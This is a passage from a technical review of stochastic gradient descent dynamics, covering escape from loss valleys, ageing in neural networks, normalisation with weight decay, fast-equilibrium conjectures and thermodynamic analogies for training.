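Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with ten hidden units that classified digits as odd or even. After training it to a nearly steady loss, they continued at a batch size of 10 and measured how long the loss took to first exceed various multiples of its starting value. The times followed the predicted power laws, but the researchers had to choose n = 9 for the best match because the Hessian's eigenvalues gave only a rough estimate of about ten. The network also didn't have to cross into another valley, so the experiment didn't test escape itself.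 The formula also assumes that the steep directions stay the same all the way to the saddle.

Tuning the learning rate can't always make escape fast. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes landscapes in which the escape rate can be arbitrarily close to zero even at the best learning rate.

### The large-deviations theorem

The differential equation and SGD may have different stationary distributions. Proofs that the equation tracks SGD usually cover a fixed length of time, but the time the equation takes to reach stationarity grows exponentially as η shrinks. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, therefore study the discrete steps directly, using large-deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events such as a long run of kicks that all point uphill.

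Suppose that the mini-batch noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. The probability that SGD follows a given path γ is then roughly exp(−S/η), where

S = (1/(2σ²)) ∫ |dγ/dt + ∇L|² dt.

A path that follows gradient flow has zero action. The reverse path, which climbs at dγ/dt = +∇L, has action (2/σ²) ∫ |∇L|² dt = 2ΔL/σ². The probability of the climb is therefore about exp(−2ΔL/(ησ²)), the Arrhenius factor at temperature ησ²/2.

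For more general noise, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, its gradient doesn't change too abruptly, and it grows without limit far from the origin.
- The points with zero gradient form a finite number of connected pieces.
- The noise averages to zero, has some variance in every direction at every point, and has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- Far from the origin, the gradient is large enough compared with the noise.
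- SGD can get from any piece to any other at a finite cost.

Under these conditions, when the learning rate η is small, SGD spends almost all its time near the zero-gradient pieces, and its probability of being near piece i is approximately proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η). This is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature η. In a talk on this work, *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions*, Malick (2026) compares the process to a particle hopping among a finite number of sites. The energy Eᵢ is the smallest total cost of a set of hops that connects every other site to site i.

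With isotropic Gaussian noise of constant strength, Eᵢ = 2Lᵢ/σ², so the deepest valley is the most probable. Noise that varies in strength can make a shallower valley more probable. Suppose valley A has a barrier of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while valley B is deeper, with a barrier of 2 and a noise variance of 4. The effective barrier, which is twice the barrier divided by the noise variance, is 2 × 1/1 = 2 for leaving A and 2 × 2/4 = 1 for leaving B. At η = 0.1, SGD is therefore about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely to be in A as in B, even though A has the higher loss. Azizian and colleagues also examine noise that grows with loss and curvature, as in Mori's model, and find that flatness then affects the probabilities more than depth does.

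The resemblance to a Boltzmann distribution is only approximate, because the theorem allows a small error in each energy and dividing by η magnifies it. At η = 0.01, an error of 0.02 changes a probability by a factor of e² ≈ 7, which would hide the twofold preference for a flatter valley. The theorem also covers only how often SGD visits each region, so probability currents may still circulate among the regions.

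The theorem does not cover overparameterised networks. As Barbieri and colleagues point out, the mini-batch noise from N examples covers at most N − 1 directions, so a network with more weights than examples always has directions without noise. The smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU units. According to Malick, it is still an open question whether the result extends to momentum or Adam.

### How long it takes to find the lowest valley

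Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) use the same approach in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* to estimate how many steps SGD needs to reach the global minimum. For small η, the average is about exp(E/η), where E now depends on the starting point as well as on the landscape and the noise. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on this average, again up to a small error in E.

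Their example is a loss on two weights with three valleys in a row, the deepest at one end. SGD starts in the middle valley. Some runs first cross into the valley at the other end, which is deeper than the middle one, and stay there so long that they dominate the average time to reach the deepest valley. The exponent in that average is therefore set by the climb from the floor of the wrong valley to the pass that leads to the deepest, rather than by the barrier between the middle valley and the deepest. In 500 simulated runs at each learning rate η, the logarithm of the average time grew linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope. The times also formed two clusters, roughly corresponding to the direct and indirect routes.

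If every local minimum of the landscape is global, the barrier height E is zero from every starting point and the waiting time no longer grows exponentially. Some wide networks provably have such landscapes, so an exponential waiting time is not inevitable in deep learning. Whether it occurs depends on whether real networks encounter barriers during training.

### Ageing

Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023) warn in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* that motion in very many dimensions often defies intuitions drawn from a few valleys, so those intuitions may mislead here. Glasses, for instance, fall out of equilibrium for a different reason. When a liquid cools quickly, its molecules can lose the ability to rearrange before they reach equilibrium, and the material then changes ever more slowly.

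To detect this, physicists let the system run for a waiting time t_w after cooling and then measure how far it moves during a further time t. For the weights of a network, the measure is

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = average over weights of [θ(t_w + t) − θ(t_w)]².

In a stationary state, the average displacement Δ depends only on the elapsed time t. In an ageing system, it also depends on the system's age t_w when the measurement starts, and older systems move more slowly. In the simplest case, Δ depends only on the ratio t/t_w, so a system that has run for 10,000 steps takes 1,000 times as long to move a given distance as one that has run for 10. Measuring displacement from a single starting time, as Kunin and colleagues did after convergence, can't reveal this dependence on age.

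The standard model for comparison is the spherical 3-spin model. It has N variables σᵢ whose squares add up to N, and its energy is a sum of products σᵢσⱼσₖ with fixed random coefficients. After sudden cooling from a very high temperature to below about 0.612, it ages without end and its energy levels off well above the lowest possible value. This happens because, as the energy falls, fewer directions lead downhill and those that remain are almost flat. Barrier crossing is not the cause, since it would take a time exponential in N.

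### Do neural networks age?

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) measured Δ in four overparameterised networks, from one with a single hidden layer to ResNet18, at constant learning rates. The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. The networks aged during this descent and stopped ageing once the loss approached zero. When the researchers divided Δ by the strength of the gradient noise at t_w, the curves for different waiting times nearly coincided and looked like ordinary diffusion.

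They conclude that the weights diffuse near the bottom of the loss landscape and that barriers play no important role. The best evidence is that the networks reached nearly zero loss, which would take a 3-spin model of similar size exponentially long. The single-hidden-layer network also aged, although theory suggests that such a network has no barriers if it is wide enough. Flat directions are therefore enough to explain the slowing.

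This late diffusion is not equilibrium, because the noise was still changing and the weights kept moving away from where they had been. The curves for ResNet18 didn't fully settle within the run, and those for larger ResNets matched less well.

The results changed when Baity-Jesi and colleagues made the network underparameterised by cutting the hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10. The loss on CIFAR-10 levelled off above zero, and Δ looked like that of a glass, with curves for different ages agreeing at short times and diverging at long ones. The researchers suggest that a phase transition separates underparameterised from overparameterised networks, although this experiment compared only these two widths.

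Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, controlled the temperature directly. They trained networks with six hidden layers on handwritten digits using SGD, then switched to Langevin dynamics and measured how long the weights took to decorrelate from their earlier positions. If the weights had to cross barriers to move, this time would grow exponentially as the temperature fell. At high temperatures it grew only as 1/T, as for free diffusion. In underparameterised networks and in networks with weight decay, it stopped growing below a certain temperature, because the slope of the loss was moving the weights. These networks aged at low temperatures, so they were still far from stationary. This was because they needed more time, not because a barrier blocked them.

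Overparameterised networks showed only the 1/T behaviour and no ageing. This fits the earlier experiment, because these measurements began after the networks had reached the floor. None of the networks showed caging, in which each molecule in a glass is temporarily trapped by its neighbours before it breaks free. The main measurement stopped when a tenth of the weights had moved by more than a small threshold, so it could have missed slower rearrangements, but a longer measurement gave similar results.

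Training becomes very slow near the interpolation threshold. Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another, to predict the next chord in Bach chorales. The time needed to reach a given small loss grew roughly as 1/(w − w_c), where w is the number of units per layer and w_c is a critical width. For two layers and a loss of 0.01 bits, w_c was about 64, so a network of width 66 would take about ten times as long to train as one of width 84. They estimated the critical widths by extrapolation, because the training time at w_c would be infinite.

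The underparameterised networks aged in the simplest way, with fluctuations that depended only on the ratio of the two times. Overparameterised networks followed the same rule at first, but stopped doing so as the loss approached the lowest level that SGD noise allowed. In three quite different experiments, then, small networks behaved more like glasses than large ones did.

### Plateaus without barriers

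Training can also stall at saddles, and deep linear networks, which simply multiply their input by several matrices, pass through a whole series of them. Suppose that the network has to learn a target matrix, and let s be the strength of one of its features, measured by a singular value. In a two-layer network with suitably aligned and balanced weights, gradient flow changes the learned strength w according to

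dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

From a small initial value w₀, w grows exponentially at first, then levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s). With w₀ = 0.001, a feature of strength 1 gets halfway after about 3.5 units of time, but a feature of strength 0.1 takes about 23. For much of the time between these two times, the loss sits on a plateau that looks like convergence. Starting with w₀ ten times smaller would delay the weaker feature by another 11.5 units.

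*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* tests whether mini-batch noise disrupts this sequence. In a six-layer network with five features to learn, SGD passed through the same plateaus and learned the features in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly, so the noise did not help the network leave the saddles sooner. In another comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn every feature, against about 30 in a simulation of the corresponding differential equation. A continuous model can therefore predict the correct order of learning and still greatly underestimate the time it takes.

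The paper also cites Wang and Jacot's result that, in linear networks, SGD can't jump from a solution with fewer features to one with more, whereas training with Langevin noise can. If some moves are possible in only one direction, detailed balance is impossible, and a network that loses a feature may never recover it.

### Solving for the path

Dynamical mean-field theory predicts the motion of a very large system without assuming that it ever settles. It replaces all the interacting variables with a single typical one, which feels the others through a memory of its own past and an extra random force. For the 3-spin model at temperature T, the typical variable obeys

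dσ/dt = −μ(t)σ(t) + 3 ∫₀ᵗ C(t,s) R(t,s) σ(s) ds + ζ(t).

Here C(t,s) is the average of σ(t)σ(s), R(t,s) is the average response at time t to a small push at time s, and μ(t) keeps the variables on their sphere. The random force ζ has covariance 2Tδ(t − s) + (3/2)C(t,s)², where the first term is the thermal noise and the second comes from the other variables. C and R are averages over σ, so the equations have to be solved together. The equations depend only on the past, so a computer can solve them step by step from the start.

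Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan solved these equations for long times in 1993. At equilibrium, C and R would depend only on t − s and satisfy R = −(1/T) dC/dt, a form of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. After sudden cooling to T = 0.5, the fast fluctuations obey this relation, but the slow, ageing motion obeys it with T replaced by about 0.88. A single system can therefore have different temperatures on different timescales, and it never reaches the Boltzmann distribution. The theory takes N to infinity first, so it excludes barrier crossings that require a time exponential in N.

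Physicists have extended the method to SGD in simple learning models. The paper on deep linear networks mentions one by Francesca Mignacco and Pierfrancesco Urbani, in which SGD reaches a non-equilibrium steady state and noisier training leaves a wider margin between the classes. Azizian and colleagues object that this work relies on heuristic arguments and a continuous approximation of SGD. The method also needs a statistical model of the data, so it can't yet predict the training path of an ordinary image classifier.

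### Lasting marks of the start

In Kerr Winter and Janssen's networks, the initial weights affected how low the loss fell. After more than 7,000 epochs of training without weight decay, some random starts had reached almost zero loss and others had not, even though the networks had enough weights to fit the data.

Early training can also commit a network to one region. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied partly trained image classifiers and continued training each pair of copies with different random mini-batches. When they made the copies at the very start, there was usually a high loss barrier on the straight line between the two final networks. When they made the copies after about 3% of training, for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, there was almost no barrier. The later noise still moved the weights but no longer took them to separate regions. This shows that the runs stayed close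 together. It doesn't show that barriers trapped them, because a curved path can avoid a barrier that lies on the straight line.

Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto blurred the training images for the first part of training and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted long enough, the network was still less accurate after another 160 epochs than one trained on sharp images throughout. Both networks had the same loss function and final training settings, so a theory based on equilibrium would predict the same accuracy.

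The noise level earlier in training may matter less. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at every step, and switched some of them from high noise to low noise partway through. According to the paper on deep linear networks, the switched networks converged to the same solution as networks trained with low noise from the beginning. But both groups started from the same weights, so the solution could still depend on those weights even if it doesn't depend on the earlier noise.

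## Networks with normalisation layers and weight decay

Most image classifiers and language models contain normalisation layers. With these layers and weight decay, training cannot come to rest at a minimum, which is one of the four outcomes. The combination also introduces a timescale of about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. This timescale can be far shorter than the time needed to cross a barrier.

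### No minimum to reach

Batch normalisation takes the summed input to a unit, subtracts its mean over the mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. If all the unit's incoming weights double, the input, the mean and the standard deviation double too, and the result stays the same. Layer normalisation, common in language models, does this across the units of a layer instead of across the batch. Either way, the loss depends on the direction of the weights that feed into the normalisation but not on their length:

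L(aθ) = L(θ) for every a > 0.

This property is called scale invariance. Differentiating with respect to a at a = 1 gives θ·∇L(θ) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to θ gives ∇L(aθ) = ∇L(θ)/a, so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|², whose gradient is λθ. The proof that no minimum exists then takes two lines:

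At a stationary point, ∇L(θ) + λθ = 0.
Multiplying by θ gives 0 + λ|θ|² = 0, so θ = 0.

At θ = 0 the weights have no direction, so the loss is undefined. At any other θ, shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing L, so the regularised loss has no stationary points. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* gives this argument and shows that it applies to any network with at least one scale-invariant group of weights. Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the divisor, which breaks the invariance when a layer's input is about as small as ε. Stationary points can exist there, but their sharpness is of order 1/ε, which is far too high for SGD to settle at them with an ordinary learning rate.

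The function the network computes could still converge, since under gradient flow the direction of the weights may settle while they shrink towards zero. With finite steps the direction does not settle, because the same learning rate turns a short vector further than a long one. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, give the example of the loss x²/(x² + y²). Gradient flow steadily lowers |x/y|, but gradient descent with weight decay is chaotic, and nearby paths separate as they approach the origin. The deep networks they trained on small data sets swung between zero loss and high loss. Near zero loss the gradient is tiny, so weight decay keeps shrinking the weights until the steps are large enough, relative to the weights, to destroy the fit. An overparameterised network may therefore never settle, even though it could otherwise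 stop once its gradient noise vanished.

### The norm balance

With weight decay, an SGD step is θ′ = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg. Each mini-batch loss is scale-invariant too, so g is perpendicular to θ, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

|θ′|² = (1 − ηλ)²|θ|² + η²|g|².

Every gradient step lengthens the weights, whichever way it points, and weight decay shortens them. Let ĝ be the length the mini-batch gradient would have if the weights had length one, so that |g| = ĝ/|θ|. Leaving out a tiny term in (ηλ)², the two effects cancel when 2ηλ|θ|² = η²ĝ²/|θ|², or

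|θ|⁴ = ηĝ²/(2λ).

A step of length ηĝ/|θ| turns a vector of length |θ| by an angle of ηĝ/|θ|². The factor η/|θ|² is the effective learning rate, which measures how fast the direction changes. At the balance it equals

η/|θ|² = √(2ηλ)/ĝ,

so each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, however large the gradients are. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), Chiley and colleagues had noticed in 2019 that this makes the relative size of the updates the same in every layer. Weight decay raises the effective learning rate as much as the learning rate itself does, since doubling either multiplies the angle by √2.

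The difference between |θ|⁴ and its balanced value shrinks by a fraction of about 4ηλ per step. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it shrinks by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55 over 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. At the balanced value, each step turns the weights by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree.

If the learning rate then drops tenfold, the timescale becomes 200,000 steps, or about 510 epochs. The effective learning rate drops tenfold at first, but as the weights shrink it rises to 1/√10, or 32%, of its old value. Li and colleagues use this to explain why the training loss and test error often rise gradually after the learning rate is cut. A run that stops soon after its last cut ends before reaching the new balance.

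Twan van Laarhoven derived the balanced norm in 2017 by assuming that the weights had already reached it. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) proves that the squared norm converges to its balanced value exponentially fast and extends the analysis to momentum. In practice ĝ changes during training, and the norm follows a running average of ĝ² over roughly the last 1/(4ηλ) steps.

A stationary distribution requires a balanced weight norm, but the norm is a single number, and the direction of the weights may still be drifting even when the norm is balanced. For a fully scale-invariant network, Yaida's stationarity relation reduces to this norm balance, so passing Yaida's test would show only that the norm had settled.

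### Forgetting the schedule

Dividing the weights by √η removes one of the two settings. With z = θ/√η, the SGD step becomes

z′ = (1 − ηλ)z − ∇ℓ(z),

where ℓ is the mini-batch loss. Only the product ηλ remains. If two runs have the same product, see the same batches and start from weights proportional to √η, they compute exactly the same function at every step. It is therefore no surprise that the final state depends on η and λ only through their product, which Li and colleagues call the intrinsic learning rate. Whether the network also forgets its starting norm and its earlier schedule is an empirical question.

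To test this, Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, keeping the last layer fixed so that the whole network was scale-invariant. Five runs followed different random schedules of learning rate and weight decay for 500 epochs, then switched to the same settings. Their accuracies, norms and effective learning rates then converged. At epoch 1,000 they cut the learning rate and removed the weight decay, and all five runs reached the same best test accuracy, about 95%. The results were similar for VGG16 and CIFAR-100.

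They also trained a four-layer network on MNIST 500 times under each of three schedules with the same product ηλ from epoch 81 onwards. For each test image, they compared how often the 500 networks from each schedule predicted each digit. The estimated difference between schedules kept falling as they included more runs, as it would if the true difference were zero and only sampling error remained. This is much better evidence than matching accuracy curves, although most networks trained on MNIST give the same prediction for most images anyway.

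They measured the timescale by disturbing networks that had already settled. Dividing η by ten and multiplying λ by ten leaves the product ηλ unchanged but cuts the effective learning rate to a tenth. The networks' recovery time was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ).

The weights themselves did not settle, as the distance between the weights at two epochs kept growing with the time between them. Averaging the weights from different epochs of one run lowered the test loss, but in other work the researchers cite, averaging the weights from separately started runs did not. So the network's position in weight space still depended on its initial weights.

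### The fast equilibrium conjecture

From these results Li and colleagues conjectured that a normalised network reaches equilibrium in function space after a number of steps of order 1/(ηλ). "Equilibrium" here means only that the distribution of predictions no longer depends on the initial distribution of the weights, and doesn't require detailed balance. If two groups of networks start from different weight distributions and train with the same constant η and λ, their distributions of the predicted class for any input should become almost identical within that time. In the strong form of the conjecture, these distributions stay almost identical even if both groups later switch to another shared schedule. The conjecture excludes pathological starts, such as a network whose units are all inactive.

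A simple calculation makes the timescale plausible. Writing out the SGD steps one after another gives

θₖ = (1 − ηλ)ᵏθ₀ − η Σⱼ (1 − ηλ)^(k−1−j) gⱼ,

with j running from 0 to k − 1. The weights are a fading sum of past gradients, and the direct contribution of the initial weights falls by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps. After 60,000 steps in the earlier example, only 5% of it is left. From then on the start matters mainly through its effect on the gradients along the way. That effect could last much longer, for instance if the start determined which valley the network entered, so this is not a proof.

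The conjecture also suggests that a large initial learning rate saves time but isn't needed for good accuracy. Li and colleagues found that networks trained with a small rate from the start reached the same test accuracy, though this took thousands of epochs.

### Descent, diffusion and tunnelling

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points*, prove a version of the conjecture for a simplified model. They hold the effective learning rate at its balanced value and follow only the direction of the weights, which is a point on a sphere. They also assume that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction along the sphere, and that every stationary point is isolated, with no flat directions. The motion is then Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to √(ηλ), and it has three stages.

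| Stage | Motion of the weights | Duration in steps | With ηλ = 0.00005, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Slide towards the bottom of the nearest valley | Order 1/√(ηλ) | 141 |
| Diffusion | Spread out within that valley | Order 1/(ηλ) | 20,000 |
| Tunnelling | Cross between valleys | Exponential in 1/√(ηλ) | e^(141C), where C depends on the barriers |

Even with C = 0.1, the last entry is more than a million steps. Between the second stage and the third, the weights are in local equilibrium, which means they have a Boltzmann distribution within each valley, but the probability of each valley is still the fraction of runs that started in its basin. The full Boltzmann distribution appears only after tunnelling, long after ordinary training would have ended.

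The result explains how training can quickly reach a temporary equilibrium even when the Arrhenius estimate gives an enormous time. But Wang and Wang point out that this equilibrium depends on the starting point, so the result doesn't confirm the whole conjecture. The network's predictions could still be independent of the starting point if different valleys contained similar functions. This is true of valleys that differ only in the order of the hidden units, but nobody has shown that the functions in other valleys are similar enough.

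The assumption of isolated minima is also unrealistic for overparameterised networks. Li, Wang and Wang (2024) remove both this assumption and the assumption of isotropic noise in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*. They allow the minima to form several smooth valleys, and prove that the weights settle into a distribution along the valley where they started. Settling takes slightly longer than 1/(ηλ), and the distribution then lasts for an exponentially long time. The theorem applies to the stochastic differential equation in the limit as ηλ goes to zero.

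It also requires noise in every direction along the valley. This condition fails when the network fits the data perfectly, because there is then no noise. It also fails for label noise under square loss, which acts only across the valley. In a very large network, the noise may cover too few directions even when the fit is imperfect.

The proofs therefore support fast local equilibrium in a mathematical model. No one has proved that real SGD steps behave this way at practical values of ηλ, or that predictions become independent of the initial valley. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the weights kept moving apart, unless the constant in front of 1/(ηλ) is large for real valleys.

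### Measuring a free energy

If training reaches a stationary state, that state may behave like a thermodynamic system. A Boltzmann distribution minimises the free energy F = U − TS, where U is the average loss, S is the entropy of the distribution over weights and T is the temperature. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured U and S in trained networks and looked for a T for which the measured values minimise F.

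They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, using 28 constant learning rates and batches of 128 images drawn independently. After every step they rescaled the weights to length one, which kept the effective learning rate constant. They used an underparameterised network with 8 channels and an overparameterised one with 64. They also tested ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100.

Entropy is hard to measure with so many weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues took 1,000 weight vectors from the training path, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links, which are longer when the vectors are more spread out. From this total they estimated the entropy up to an unknown constant, which cancels when comparing learning rates. But 1,000 points are very few for a space with so many dimensions, and they acknowledge that the estimate may be biased.

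In the small network, both the average loss and the entropy levelled off during training, except at the lowest learning rates, and both rose with the learning rate. For F to be lowest at the learning rate actually used, its derivative there must be zero, which gives

T = dU/dS.

The resulting temperature rose steadily with the learning rate between 0.00018 and 0.01. They excluded lower rates, where training hadn't levelled off, and higher ones, where the weights' movement was close to a random walk on the sphere.

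The large network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.0052. At lower rates, its loss and entropy were still falling after 1.6 million steps. The researchers calculated dU/dS from the changes over time within each of these runs and found that it fell steadily towards zero. They interpret this as a sharp transition to zero temperature, at which SGD simply minimises the loss. This interpretation is consistent with gradient noise disappearing at a perfect fit, but they didn't observe the end point. As a network approaches a true perfect fit, mini-batch gradients shrink in proportion to the full gradient, but here they shrank only as its 0.78th power. With smaller training sets, the exponent came close to 1. For the full 50,000 images, the researchers can't tell whether the gradients would eventually vanish or level off.

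### What a fitted temperature can test

The minimum itself is no evidence for the theory, because T is chosen so that the free energy is minimal. The researchers acknowledge that the condition holds "by construction". The theory can still be tested by checking whether such a T exists over a wide range of learning rates and rises with the learning rate. If U and S both rise with η, this means checking whether the curve of U against S bends upwards. The researchers also compare only the distributions that SGD produced at other learning rates, whereas a Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy of all possible distributions.

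Many states that are not at equilibrium would pass this test. In any quadratic bowl with constant noise and small steps, the covariance of the weights is proportional to η. With D weights, U is then proportional to η, S is (D/2) log η plus a constant, and dU/dS = 2U/D. This temperature is well defined and rises with η, whatever the shape of the noise. The earlier two-weight example with a circulating current also passes, although it constantly produces entropy.

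A stricter test would use the temperature to predict a quantity that was not used in the fit. For instance, the variance of the loss in a Boltzmann distribution equals T² dU/dT. In the two-weight example, the variance is 19% larger than this, so the test would show that the distribution is not Boltzmann. Another test would be to change the batch size, which was the same in all the experiments, and check whether the temperature changes as predicted.

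Over a moderate range of learning rates, the measured average loss and local spread of the weights level off and vary smoothly with η. This makes a stationary state plausible in the small network, but it doesn't distinguish equilibrium from a steady state with currents.

### Weight decay as pressure

When the norm is free to change, the analogy extends to pressure and volume. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, use weight decay as the pressure, p = λ, and half the squared norm as the volume, V = |θ|²/2. Suppose that the noise is isotropic along the sphere, with variance σ² in each of its d − 1 directions when the weights have length one, and that it dominates the gradient. Then ĝ² = (d − 1)σ², the temperature is T = ησ²/(2|θ|²), and the norm balance becomes

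pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2.

This is the ideal gas law, but so far it only renames the quantities in the norm balance. In the analogy, SGD also minimises the Gibbs energy G = U − TS + pV, where pV is the weight-decay penalty. The entropy contains (d − 1) log|θ|, because a larger sphere has more surface area, so the norm balances the penalty against the entropy. Setting the derivative of G with respect to |θ| to zero recovers the gas law in the form |θ|² = (d − 1)T/λ.

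The researchers first simulated a three-dimensional model with isotropic noise, and it matched all their thermodynamic predictions. They then trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. The noise in real training is not isotropic, so an unknown function, much like Chaudhari and Soatto's implicit potential, replaces the loss as the energy. Because they didn't know this function, the researchers couldn't check whether G was minimal and could test only two predictions.

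The first was the norm, which the formula predicted closely from the measured noise, except when η and λ were both large. But the noise strength varied, mainly with ηλ, whereas the ideal-gas model assumes it is fixed.

The second was a Maxwell relation, an equation between derivatives that holds in thermodynamics because both come from the same energy function. Here it becomes

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2,

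where each derivative keeps the other setting fixed. After smoothing the noisy entropy estimates, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that the two sides agreed to within about 3%. Each estimate used 1,000 weight vectors saved every 25 steps, so it measured how far the weights spread over 25,000 steps and could have missed slower wandering.

### Gas laws without equilibrium

Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, shows that the Maxwell relation doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Multiplying η by α and dividing λ by α leaves ηλ unchanged, so by the substitution z = θ/√η the directions keep their distribution while the weights become √α times longer. Stretching d − 1 dimensions by √α raises the entropy by ((d − 1)/2) log α, which is the relation above. The argument works for any stationary state, with or without currents, and for steps of any size. The agreement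 within 3% is therefore a good check on the symmetry and the entropy estimates, but it isn't evidence of equilibrium.

The symmetry weakens in ordinary networks because they also train weights that are not scale-invariant, such as those in the output layer. In a simulation with three scale-invariant groups of weights, the right-hand side of the relation was 30, as predicted, when the output weight was frozen, and about 35 when it was trained with the same changing learning rate.

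Itin also corrects the gas law for finite steps. As the section on step sizes showed, a direction of curvature h fluctuates more than the continuous theory predicts, by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). The extra fluctuation makes the gradients larger, which lengthens the weights. If all directions on the sphere have the same curvature h, the balance becomes

p(V − b) = RT, with b = ηh/4.

Van der Waals added the same correction for gases whose molecules take up space. When the curvature differs between directions, RT is multiplied by the average of 1/(1 − b/V) over all directions. In simulations on a 51-dimensional sphere, this formula predicted the norm to within 0.03%, even when the steepest direction was at 95% of its stability threshold, while the ideal gas law was wrong by up to 48%. The formula assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum. With the AdamW optimiser (Adam with separate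 weight decay), the correction has the opposite sign.

A network with several normalised layers may be out of equilibrium even if each layer satisfies its norm balance. Each layer has its own norm and therefore its own effective learning rate. With isotropic noise, a layer with d weights that satisfies this balance has a temperature proportional to ĝ/(d − 1), which generally differs between layers. If the loss couples two layers at different temperatures and their noise is independent, a probability current circulates. As in unnormalised networks, noise proportional to the Hessian restores detailed balance, whatever the norms.

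To look for irreversibility directly, Itin compares the curvature before and after a step Δ, using

A = Δᵀ[H(θ′) − H(θ)]Δ.

Swapping the order of the two positions changes the sign of A. A must therefore average to zero in a reversible process, and a nonzero average means that a recording of the process would look different played backwards. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed this asymmetry. But a network that is still drifting can also show it, and Itin doesn't assume that the runs had become fully stationary. The measurements are therefore evidence against equilibrium during the observed part of training, but they don't establish whether the networks had reached a steady state with currents or were still drifting.

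## Large language model training and learning-rate schedules

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, seems unlikely to reach equilibrium. A run usually goes through its text about once, so nearly every batch is new. Shuffling therefore creates no correlations between epochs, and the model can't eliminate the gradient noise by fitting its training data perfectly. Some models are trained on the same text repeatedly, such as those with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026).

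The loss of a large language model is still falling when the training run stops. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, describes a fast initial drop followed by a long slow phase. The relative sizes of the weight matrices' singular values stabilise early, at about the time the slow phase begins. The optimiser is usually AdamW instead of SGD, and the learning rate changes during training. In a warmup–stable–decay schedule, it rises from near zero, stays constant for most of the run and falls rapidly at the end.

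Such a network can't have a Boltzmann distribution over all its weights at one fixed temperature. But it could be in local equilibrium if some directions settle well before the learning rate and the other weights change much.

### A river at the bottom of a valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose that the loss of a language model resembles a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along its floor. The simplest version has one weight x across the valley and one weight s along it:

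L(x, s) = c(s) + ½a(s)x².

Here c(s) is the height of the river and a(s) is the curvature of the sides. If c(s) = −s and a is constant, the river runs downhill forever, so the loss has no minimum and the Boltzmann formula can't be normalised at any temperature.

The weight x settles anyway. With Langevin noise at temperature T, it reaches a Gaussian distribution with variance T/a, which adds ½a × T/a = T/2 to the expected loss. With N steep directions,

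⟨L⟩ ≈ c(s) + NT/2.

Ten directions at T = 0.01 add a total of 0.05 to the average loss, whatever their curvatures. Meanwhile, s keeps moving downstream. If a = 10, η = 0.01 and the river has a slope of 0.01, the effect of x's starting point mostly fades in about ten steps, while s needs 10,000 steps to move one unit.

Wen and colleagues prove a version for many weights, assuming a straight river, small steps and noise only across the valley. The progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and the excess loss is proportional to the current learning rate. (They print an excess of ησ²/2 per steep direction, where σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient, but their own update rule gives half that, in agreement with T/2.)

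Steep directions contribute equally to the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all of them. If the noise grows with curvature, steeper directions contribute more. Their total contribution is then η tr C/(4B), with the trace taken over the steep directions. This total is still proportional to η, so a loss that rises linearly with the learning rate is weak evidence that the contributions are equal.

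### The entropic force

The fluctuations across the valley also affect the motion along it. The downhill force on s is −∂L/∂s = −c′(s) − ½a′(s)x². Since x moves much faster than s, we can replace x² by its average, T/a(s):

average force = −c′(s) − (T/2) a′(s)/a(s) = −c′(s) − (T/2) d(log a)/ds.

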